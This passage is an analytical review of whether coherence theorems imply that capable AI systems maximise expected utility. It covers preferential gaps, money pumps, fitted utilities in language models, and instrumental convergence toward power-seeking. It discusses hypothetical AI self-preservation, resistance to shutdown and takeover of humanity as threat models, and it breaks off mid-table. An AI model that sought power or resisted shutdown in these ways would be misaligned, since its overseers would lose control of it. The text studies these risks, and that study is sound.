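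Dutch book arguments involve a guaranteed loss. Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain will pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60 pence for one worth £1 if it doesn't. They spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather. This shows that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, but it puts no constraint on what an agent wants.

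Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to proving that capable agents maximise expected utility. Roughly, it shows that an agent's policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities if no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

Omohundro overlooked completeness in his derivation. He argued that an agent without vulnerabilities has no circular preferences, and then treated the absence of circles as if it guaranteed a full ranking of the options. But an agent that can't compare some of its options can lack a full ranking without having circular preferences.

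It can be proved that if an agent has a price, positive or negative, for every swap between two states of the world, and no sequence of swaps returns it to its starting state with less money, then its preferences contain no cycles. This is a theorem about money pumps, so the claim that no "coherence theorems" exist depends on a narrow definition of the term. But the theorem also assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every swap can compare any two states.

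### Preferential gaps

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose will pick one, but it may still violate completeness by having a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one of the options. Indifference is different, because someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer either pot as soon as it gets an eleventh. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and adding a dollar to the egg may not make them prefer it.

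No utility function can represent this gap. If the owner has no preference between the egg and the album, the two would need the same utility. The egg plus a dollar would also need the same utility as the album, and therefore the same utility as the egg alone. But the owner prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

Preferential gaps are common. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call incomplete preferences "ubiquitous in ordinary life" and argue that decision theory should cover them. Data on human preferences can omit these gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting comparisons for aligning AI systems because it forces people to pick one of two answers, without letting them say the two are incomparable.

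The simplest money pump against gaps has two steps. A trader first offers the owner the album in exchange for the egg. The owner doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so they might accept. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. The owner doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar, so they might accept again. They would then have the egg back but one dollar less, even though they knew about both offers from the beginning.

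But their preferences do not require them to make either trade. They can avoid any risk of loss by never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. Accepting the album meant turning down the egg, so they refuse the egg less a dollar, which is worse than the egg, and keep the album. Refusing does not go against their preferences, because they did not prefer the egg less a dollar to the album.

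Nor does the policy force the agent to act against its preferences in longer series of choices, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the policy did force the agent to take an option Y when it preferred another option X, because X was worse than something it had turned down earlier. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than what it had turned down. But an agent with foresight would not have gone on to a choice in which every option was worse than something it was giving up.

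Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a formal version by adapting a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality does not require complete preferences. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent first rules out any plans still open to it that are unacceptable by its current preferences. It then picks any remaining plan that was not worse than any other remaining plan at an earlier stage.

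Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when outcomes are uncertain. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences do not change and contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. Such an agent avoids exploitation without maximising expected utility, so the first premise of the argument is false as it stands.

### Gustafsson's defence of the axioms

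Gustafsson thinks that rationality does require complete preferences. He agrees that the two-step pump is weak, because the trader may end up merely exchanging an album for an egg. His own pump for completeness has four offers. The owner of the egg may

1. pay $1 to end the dealing and keep the egg,
2. pay $2 to end the dealing and keep the egg,
3. swap the egg for the album, or
4. swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

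The owner gets the offers in this order, each only after refusing the one before. An owner who refuses them all keeps the egg and pays nothing. Gustafsson assumes that the owner's gap is wide enough that charging a dollar or two for either option would not close it.

At the fourth offer, the owner might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving them with the album less a dollar, which is worse than the album, and cannot lead to anything they prefer to the album, so a cautious owner would accept it. At the second offer, they would be choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and again might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving them with the egg less $2 and cannot lead to anything they prefer to the egg less $1, so they accept it and pay the dollar.

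An owner with a policy of never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down will escape this pump too. Having refused to pay $1, they will not pay $2. They may take the album at the third offer. If they don't, they will refuse the album minus a dollar at the fourth. They end up with the egg or the album and have paid nothing.

Gustafsson's argument therefore depends on ruling the policy out. He does so with a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which what it is rational to choose depends only on the options the agent can still reach. By the fourth offer, the agent can no longer get the album without a charge, and Gustafsson regards having passed it up as a sunk cost. He considers a rule much like the policy, under which an agent sticks to a plan unless it prefers to abandon it. He concedes that this rule would block his money pump if rationality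 required it, but he cannot see what would be irrational about abandoning the plan.

That is a reasonable claim about rationality but a much weaker prediction about machines. Engineers might build in a policy that protects an agent from loss and never goes against its preferences, training might produce one, or the agent might adopt one, whether or not rationality requires it. The policy works only if the agent keeps track of what it has turned down, because a system that forgot its earlier refusals could still lose the dollar.

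Gustafsson also gives a money-pump argument for independence. Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing added to each option, so these preferences violate independence.

This person might hold a ticket with a two-in-three chance of leading to a coin toss for $3 million, and a broker might announce that he will offer $1 million in place of the toss if the ticket gets that far. The holder knows they would accept, so the ticket becomes a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they like less than the original gamble. They will pay the broker a dollar now to withdraw the offer, although they could have kept the original gamble for nothing by refusing to deal with him at all.

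This pump does not depend on completeness, but it works only against outright reversals of preference. The theorem needs a stronger form of independence, which requires the original preference to carry over to the mixed lotteries. Gustafsson's argument for the stronger form assumes completeness, as do his arguments for transitivity and continuity. If the pump for completeness fails, it cannot support that premise in these three arguments.

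Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. Offered a choice of A or C, it might take C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. If it knows those trades are coming, it can take A at the start.

There is no true money pump for continuity. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who will not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. This person would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death of 1 per cent, one in a million or less. Gustafsson calls his argument against such preferences "almost a money-pump argument", because the person gets something for each payment. He needs an extra principle to count this as exploitation, and he admits that it may be less plausible than the principle behind the other pumps.

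A capable AI system might well have preferences like these. One designed to promote well-being might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and would give something up to avoid even a tiny chance of it. The system would still not be easy to swindle with a promise of infinite benefits for £100, because it would have to consider whether the promise was a lie and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

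### Whether agents would close their own gaps

Even if nobody can exploit an agent with preferential gaps, the agent might do better without them. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that it would, and so has a reason to complete its preferences. Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier, but changed his mind after a counterargument from Nate Soares of MIRI.

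In Wentworth and Lorell's example, John and David share a pizza. Both like sausage most and cheese least. In between, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They exchange their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no preference between anchovy and either of those.

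| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Suppose John and David start with cheese, and someone will offer them either mushroom and then anchovy, or anchovy and then pepperoni, with equal probability. In the first case they accept mushroom, and John vetoes anchovy. In the second they accept anchovy, and David vetoes pepperoni. They have an even chance of ending up with mushroom or anchovy, which gives David an expected utility of 2 and John 1.5.

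They could instead agree beforehand that John will not veto a change from mushroom to anchovy and that David will not veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. They would then have an even chance of getting anchovy or pepperoni, and each would gain 0.5, because the chance of anchovy would stay the same and pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom, would replace mushroom.

If one pair of offers is more likely than the other, the agreement can be randomised. For example, if anchovy followed by pepperoni is twice as likely, David can toss a coin when they sign and give up his veto only if it lands heads, which again leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged.

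After the original agreement, the pair have a ranking with no gaps: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, then cheese. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind has an incentive to commit to more complete preferences, and that the process stops only when the agent has become a utility maximiser.

Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in their own argument. It requires John and David to have the same beliefs about which offers are likely. It also makes them oddly short-sighted, since they plan ahead when they sign the agreement but consider only the next pizza when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this mix of foresight and short-sightedness could arise if a designer, evolution or a training process shaped the preferences in advance. They also suggest versions of the argument for agents that plan ahead throughout or disagree about the odds, but do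 not work these out in full.

Petersen objects that the losses come from the trading rule. John and David refuse every pizza that they don't both prefer to the one they have. An agent with the same gaps in its preferences could compare whole plans instead. It would see that accepting anchovy when it has mushroom, and pepperoni when it has anchovy, is better than refusing both, and it would choose that plan without changing its preferences.

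Wentworth doubted that this made much difference. He thought an agent that follows Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that one choice does not reveal a complete ranking. An agent offered A, B and a slightly better version of A might take B today and the better version of A tomorrow. Petersen compared such an agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that does not mean it prefers hay.

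Petersen also examined agents that come across options they had never considered. Repeated choices can then force such an agent to favour one of two options that it cannot compare. But suppose its options fall into classes, and it can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. At least one option from each class then always remains open to it, so the gaps in its preferences may shrink but never all disappear.

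Wentworth's point matters most when people care about what an agent does after it has picked a plan. Elliott Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design agents that do not resist being shut down, and such an agent would be of little use if it picked a plan and then resisted shutdown to carry it out. Petersen has the stronger argument on whether capable agents must be utility maximisers, because no single utility function fixed in advance would account for what the agent does in each new situation.

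Wentworth and Lorell also apply their argument to financial markets. They note that most economists deny that real markets have the preferences of a single utility maximiser. If the economists are right, they argue, someone could make money by arranging the contracts that would complete those preferences. Alternatively, the preferences may remain incomplete because such contracts would cost more to design, negotiate and enforce than they would bring in. A single AI system might find it easier to make a bargain with itself, but it would still have to find the gaps in its preferences and predict which choices it would face.

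### Whether capable systems avoid exploitation

The argument also needs the premise that capable agents will not suffer pointless losses. There is some reason to believe this, since engineers work to make AI systems competent, customers abandon the ones that aren't, and AI systems increasingly help to improve their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should also make systems less exploitable.

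But successful organisations can be exploitable. A company board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences even if each director's preferences are consistent. If Alice ranks three investments X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then a majority prefers X to Y (Alice and Carol), Y to Z (Alice and Bob), and Z to X (Bob and Carol). Companies still use majority votes in competitive markets, presumably because nobody manages to exploit these circular preferences or because the advantages of voting outweigh the losses.

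Bostrom's point about the cunning bookmaker also applies to money pumps, which do harm only if someone operates them. The trader has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to offer. Gustafsson sets this aside because he thinks an agent's rationality should not depend on the situations it happens to meet, so even a very unlikely pump counts against its preferences. That makes sense for a theory of rationality, but an engineer has little reason to remove a weakness that no one will ever exploit.

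Coherent preferences also do not protect an agent from most of the ways people take advantage of one another. A fraudster can still lie to an expected-utility maximiser, an employer can use economic power over it, and a skilled investor can profit from knowing more than it does.

Becoming coherent also takes effort, which an agent could instead put into learning to spot fraud. Exact maximisation is infeasible because, as *Math for AI safety* notes, there are exponentially many possible courses of events. An agent can save computation by describing the world more coarsely, but it then misses distinctions that may matter. Greater intelligence may make consistency harder, because an agent that notices more differences between situations has more preferences to reconcile.

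An AI system with circular preferences might also have reasons not to give its successor consistent ones. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could build a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to exchange C for A, which the first system considers worse than C.

These considerations are compatible with the weaker claim that competition and training push AI systems towards coherence, most strongly in situations that the systems often meet or that others try to exploit. Reinforcement learning may add to this pressure because it scores a system's actions with a numerical reward. Even so, a system could remain incoherent in rare situations, and could keep its preferential gaps in all situations if it had a policy that made them harmless.

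## What it predicts to call a system a utility maximiser

Even if a capable AI system maximises expected utility, predicting what it will do requires some knowledge of its utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that without such knowledge, calling a system a utility maximiser rules out no behaviour. The description therefore cannot show that a system is goal-directed, meaning that it acts to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances.

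### The twitching robot

Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Call everything that happens while it operates a history, h, and define a utility function over histories:

U(h) = 1 if h is the history the robot actually produces, and 0 otherwise

No history has a utility above 1, so no robot could do better by this standard. If chance events affect the robot's surroundings, the function can instead give 1 to every history in which the robot always follows its program, and 0 to the rest. Following the program then guarantees a utility of 1, and departing from it can only lower the expected utility. The same construction works for any behaviour, including a bottle cap's.

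Unlike Shah's robot, a robot that tried to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to guard its power supply, because it could not twitch with a flat battery. Shah's robot does nothing to protect itself. If it breaks down after an hour, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns 1 to the history in which it twitches for an hour and then breaks down.

The construction also makes behaviour that looks like a money pump consistent with utility maximisation. An agent that pays for a series of swaps and ends up with the apple it started with may value an apple at three o'clock more than an apple at noon. People often pay to end up where they started. For example, an airline isn't exploiting a tourist who buys a ticket to Paris and another one home.

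The preferential gaps that some agents have do not contradict Shah. The gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album rules out only a utility function that treats the egg and the album as the outcomes. If whole histories are the outcomes, some utility function will fit whatever the owner ends up choosing.

The case for treating advanced AI as a utility maximiser therefore also depends on the assumption that doing so helps people predict what the AI will do. This assumption is false if any utility function is allowed. In an argument that goal-directed systems are dangerous, "goal-directed" also cannot mean "representable by some utility function", because bottle caps fit that definition and are harmless.

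### Pressure towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts Shah's construction and notes that Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agrees with him. But she thinks it shows only that coherence rules out no behaviour. Coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others.

Grace also argues that an agent can look coherent when it isn't. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer could invent a utility function that favours this sequence. But suppose the program wants its user to have gym access and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison. It is now paying $6 for little more than it had for $5, so the program or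 its makers have a reason to correct the inconsistency.

Her other example is two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars are behaving identically, but the second is more likely to drive off once its couple settles the argument.

Grace expects a system that removes its inconsistencies to end up much as it was, but less conflicted. If it wavers between valuing a red ball at ten blue balls and valuing it at fifteen, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing something unrelated. Because internal conflict wastes effort, the revised system would usually pursue its original aims more effectively. An AI system that began by caring about money or clicks would be unlikely to become a robot that does nothing but twitch.

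This is a good reply to the claim that coherence predicts nothing. But the ball example is weaker than it looks, because an agent with no preference at any price between ten and fifteen has a preferential gap, and with the right policy it can keep that gap without losing anything.

The strength of the pressure is also unknown. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary written mainly by Grace, lists the conditions under which the pressure would change a system. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, and it must want to avoid a loss large enough to make the problem a priority. Outsiders with power over the system, such as its makers, could make the change instead. Grace observes that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made humans coherent.

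According to the summary, the pressure towards goal-directedness applies "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness". Grace's argument is therefore a reason to expect existing goals to become sharper, but it doesn't explain why an AI system would have goals about the outside world to begin with.

Training might supply them. If engineers reward a system for results, they will tend to weed out versions that waste effort returning to where they started. This is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but the forecast rests on how people train AI systems, not on a theorem about preferences.

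### Which utility functions should count

One way to make the description "utility maximiser" informative is to restrict which utility functions count. If any function of whole histories counts, the description rules out no behaviour. Counting only functions of the world's state at a single moment would be too strict, since it would exclude an agent that cares about how things came about, for instance whether it kept a promise. A common compromise is to count only fairly simple functions of outcomes, such as the number of paperclips in existence.

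In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected-utility maximiser. Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves better by asking what would help it win than by working through its code by hand. But a short program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the twitching robot just as well as one that models the whole world and searches for the action with the highest utility.

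Fernandez offers two versions of the test. In the first, the best model is whichever saves the observer the most effort, so the answer depends on what the observer knows. Shah replied that many people's best model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal, but they need not fear that it will take over the world. In the second, the best model is the shortest program that predicts the behaviour. This version depends much less on the observer, though it still depends somewhat on the programming language.

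A reader of the post pointed out that someone would have to work out how a proposed AI system behaves before they could tell whether a maximiser is the best model of it. If they can do that, they can probably check directly whether it would deceive people.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turned a similar idea into a measurement. They work with policies, which are rules that tell a system what to do in each state. One way to generate a policy is to pick an action at random for each state. Another is to pick a random reward function and find a policy that earns nearly as much reward as possible. A policy's goal-directedness is a ratio:

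G(π) = P(π if generated from a reward function) / P(π if generated at random)

A stricter version uses sparse reward functions, which give significant reward in only a few states. Earning such a reward usually requires planning several steps ahead. The twitching robot would presumably score low, because few sparse reward functions make twitching the best policy.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. They computed the best policy for half of them and assigned random policies to the other half, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which goal-directed policies were less likely to do. Goal-directed policies also tended to reach states with more options.

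Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on only one token per sequence. A classifier could tell the two kinds of copy apart by their internal activity, even when they were trained on different problems. But this is weak evidence about goals, because sparse feedback is a feature of the training, and a model that receives it need not plan ahead.

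Any restriction on utility functions must also match the AI systems that people will actually build, and showing that it does takes evidence about those systems. If that evidence showed that a system pursues money and plans well, we could already predict a good deal about its behaviour, and learning that it maximises expected utility might tell us little more.

### Fitting utilities to language models

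In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model pairs of outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

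They assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average. If outcome x has an average utility of μx and a variance of σx², and likewise for y, then the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ turns a distance along the bell curve into a probability. If x is 1 point better on average than the alternative and each variance is ½, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the averages and variances to each model's answers, then tested them on choices held back from the fitting.

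The fit improved as models grew. In the largest, the chance that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if each pairwise choice were random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at its expected utility.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

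The results are good evidence that the models' answers are not haphazard. They are much weaker evidence that the models have complete preferences, because the models could only answer "A" or "B". The owner of the egg and the album would also have to pick one, and a researcher would record a choice even though the owner had no preference.

Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness, meaning how reliably a model picks the same outcome, as a rough measure of completeness. But an agent can be indifferent between many options and still have complete preferences. When models were undecided, they often chose the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to choose "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". The researchers interpreted this as an expression of indifference, and found that the utilities fitted better when they averaged over both orders of the options.

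A preferential gap could produce the same pattern. A researcher could distinguish a gap from indifference by adding a dollar to one option and checking whether the model now reliably chose it, as an indifferent agent would. The statistical model can't distinguish the two, because it can represent a gap as a large variance, so that a small improvement barely changes the odds.

Later work has varied the format. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer moral dilemmas with "Equal" or "Depends" instead of choosing one of two actions, and reports how often they do. It excludes those answers when ranking the models' values, so the rankings still cover only the cases in which a model chose one of the actions. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compares different versions of an outcome with a fixed alternative. This is closer to the test with the extra dollar, but the model must still answer "A" or "B".

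The "completeness index" in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures the probability that the model's answer is one of the options offered. A model that always picked an option would get a perfect score even if it had no preference between them.

Fitted utilities may also depend on how the questions are worded. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, introduced typing errors and relabelled the options. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. But every version still forced a choice, and larger changes to a question can affect the results. From GPT-4o's forced choices, the researchers calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. It is unclear whether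 the forced choices are better evidence of the model's values than the denial is.

### Whether more capable systems are less coherent

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, proposed the opposite trend. His "hot mess" theory holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, and that a single goal describes them less well. He asked one group of people to rank various AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The second group tended to rank entities as less coherent if the first group had ranked them as more intelligent. But the rankings are impressions, and people may call an organisation incoherent because it has many goals, even if it pursues each one well.

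Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers including Sohl-Dickstein, several of them affiliated with Anthropic, tested the idea on AI models. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A model scores 0 if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

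They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher when a model reasoned for longer or took more actions, even among attempts at the same task.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

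Averaging several answers reduced the variance roughly in proportion to their number, but an agent acting in the world often cannot undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Error-incoherence can be high even when most people would call a model's behaviour quite consistent. Suppose a model's code passes a single software check with probability p. Under the formulas used for software repairs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so on that check it equals p, the pass rate. A model that always fails scores 0, and one that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9.

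In October, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found a related problem in the multiple-choice tests behind the results on model size. On these tests, if a model's most common answer to a question is correct, the formula counts all its error on that question as variance. A model that answers correctly 29 times out of 30 therefore gets the maximum error-incoherence on that question.

Hägele and colleagues add up variance and error across all questions before dividing variance by error, so a question with rare slips has little effect on the result. But as a model improves, it usually starts to correctly answer some questions that it used to get wrong consistently. That can raise its error-incoherence even as its answers become more reliable. This may explain part of the rise in error-incoherence on hard questions. The finding about long reasoning is more secure, because longer and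 shorter attempts at the same questions were about equally accurate.

A model may also get a science question wrong because it doesn't know the answer, not because it has a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers and believe the training goals for them were not badly specified. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. Their results therefore do not rule out a capable system that consistently pursues what its developers mistakenly rewarded.

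### Consistent choices, search and stable goals

Calling a system a "utility maximiser" suggests that it chooses consistently, searches for means to its ends and keeps one goal over time. A system can have some of these properties without the others. A table listing 500 outcomes in order of preference gives perfectly consistent answers but doesn't search for ways to achieve any of them. A satellite navigation system searches for the best route to whatever destination the driver enters, but keeps that destination only until the driver enters another. A novelist may spend ten years trying to finish a book while making inconsistent choices about when to write.

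Most of the evidence in *Utility Engineering* is about how consistently models choose between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, which suggests that its ranking of outcomes exists inside the model and not only in its answers. But this isn't evidence that the model searches for ways to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

Their closest test of whether models value things as means to ends used 20 scenarios in which one situation makes a good result more likely than another does. For example, hard work makes promotion more likely. In larger models, the value placed on each situation more closely matched the value of its likely results. The match disappeared when the researchers assumed unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. The models seem to value hard work about as much as its usual results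 justify, but they could have learned this from human writing without planning anything.

The evidence on stable goals is mixed. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their preferences had reversed, and filling the prompt with unrelated software logs barely changed the preferences tested. But the preferences depended heavily on the role a model was given. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A consistent set of preferences may therefore belong to one of the many characters a model can play.

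Fine-tuning also changed a model's preferences. After the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

The argument that superintelligence would be dangerous depends more on an agent's ability to find means to its goals, and on the stability of those goals, than on perfectly consistent preferences. An agent that is good at finding means and keeps a goal long enough to act on it may have a use for money or computing power, even if its preferences are inconsistent enough for a trader to occasionally exploit them for a small profit. A model that consistently ranks outcomes, such as getting a kayak or a change in the poverty rate, may never try to bring any of them about.

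## From goals to power-seeking: instrumental convergence

Money and computing power are among the things that would help an agent reach almost any goal. Omohundro and Bostrom each listed such things, and later writers have argued from these lists that a superintelligence would seek power over people.

### What almost any agent would want

Omohundro expected AI systems to improve themselves, guard their goals, protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on his Self-Aware Systems site, he explained several of these drives in one sentence each, using chess as the example. For instance, an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to get more resources if they would help it play better. He recalled audience members at his lectures standing up, red in the face, to shout that economics doesn't describe intelligence.

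Omohundro's claims are hard to dispute because they are conditional. They don't specify how often more resources would help an agent, or how much the agent values what it would have to give up to get them.

Bostrom listed five convergent goals: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. A software agent can copy itself, so it may not care whether any particular copy survives, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

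Better technology helps an agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs, but it is worth pursuing only if the gain outweighs the resources needed to develop it and learn to use it. Bostrom also points out that whether a technology is better depends on whose goals are considered. The Luddite weavers had good instrumental reasons to oppose mechanised looms, which made the textile industry more efficient but made their skills obsolete.

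People gather much of their wealth to gain status, but Bostrom argues that a machine with no rivals to impress could still have reason to keep gathering resources. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to work out better ways of running that region and to build defences around it. He assumes that self-replicating spacecraft could gather such resources with very little effort. An agent without that technology, or with equally powerful rivals, might not find expansion worthwhile.

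In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) restate the argument with more emphasis on competition. They compare AI systems to drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. They expect a superintelligence built with current methods to care about many strange things, none of which it could best achieve by keeping people happy, alive and free. If some of those preferences can always be satisfied further, it will always have a use for more resources.

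According to Yudkowsky and Soares, such a machine would have a reason to act against people quickly. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the first might then have to share the universe's resources with it or risk destruction. This argument assumes that the machine is confident of winning, since a machine with poor chances might do better by cooperating.

### Three claims about power

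Most of the items on these lists are forms of power, or ways of getting it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

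Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis makes the first two claims and presents the second as following from the first. Thorstad denies that it follows. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may refuse to advance one at the expense of the rest.

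The third claim is much stronger than the second. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, so he pursues power to some degree, as most people do. But few people rob banks, and very few try to take over the world. Most people would find world domination unappealing even if they thought they could achieve it.

Thorstad asks too much when he says that defenders of the argument must show that AI agents would be "utterly unconcerned" with the consequences of disempowering humanity. An agent could care about people to some extent and still disempower them if it cared enough about something else, a possibility Thorstad describes later in the paper. The argument also doesn't need most agents to behave this way. Joseph Carlsmith, whose version Thorstad examines, says only that some AI systems with undesirable goals will seek power over people. But the fewer agents the claim covers, the less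 anyone can establish it by pointing out that power is useful for almost any goal.

### A theorem about optimal agents

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) represented goals as reward functions so that they could count how many goals "a wide range of goals" covers. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent follows an optimal policy, which earns as much reward over time as any policy could. Turner and colleagues asked which actions would be optimal for most reward functions.

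They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging the best result the agent could get over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and R is a reward function. V*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from s onwards by acting optimally for R. γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change its current state. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step.

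Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A machine in a shutdown state can only stay there, so its power is the average reward, ½. A machine that can either stay or move permanently to one other state can pick the better of the two. The higher of two such rewards averages ⅔, so this machine has more power.

The theorem starts with any reward function and does not assume random rewards. Turner and colleagues permute the function, changing which states get which rewards. An option "tends" to be optimal if at least as many permutations favour it as favour the alternative.

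Consider an agent that can shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose between two others, A and B. If the three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them:

| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on for A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on for A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on for B |
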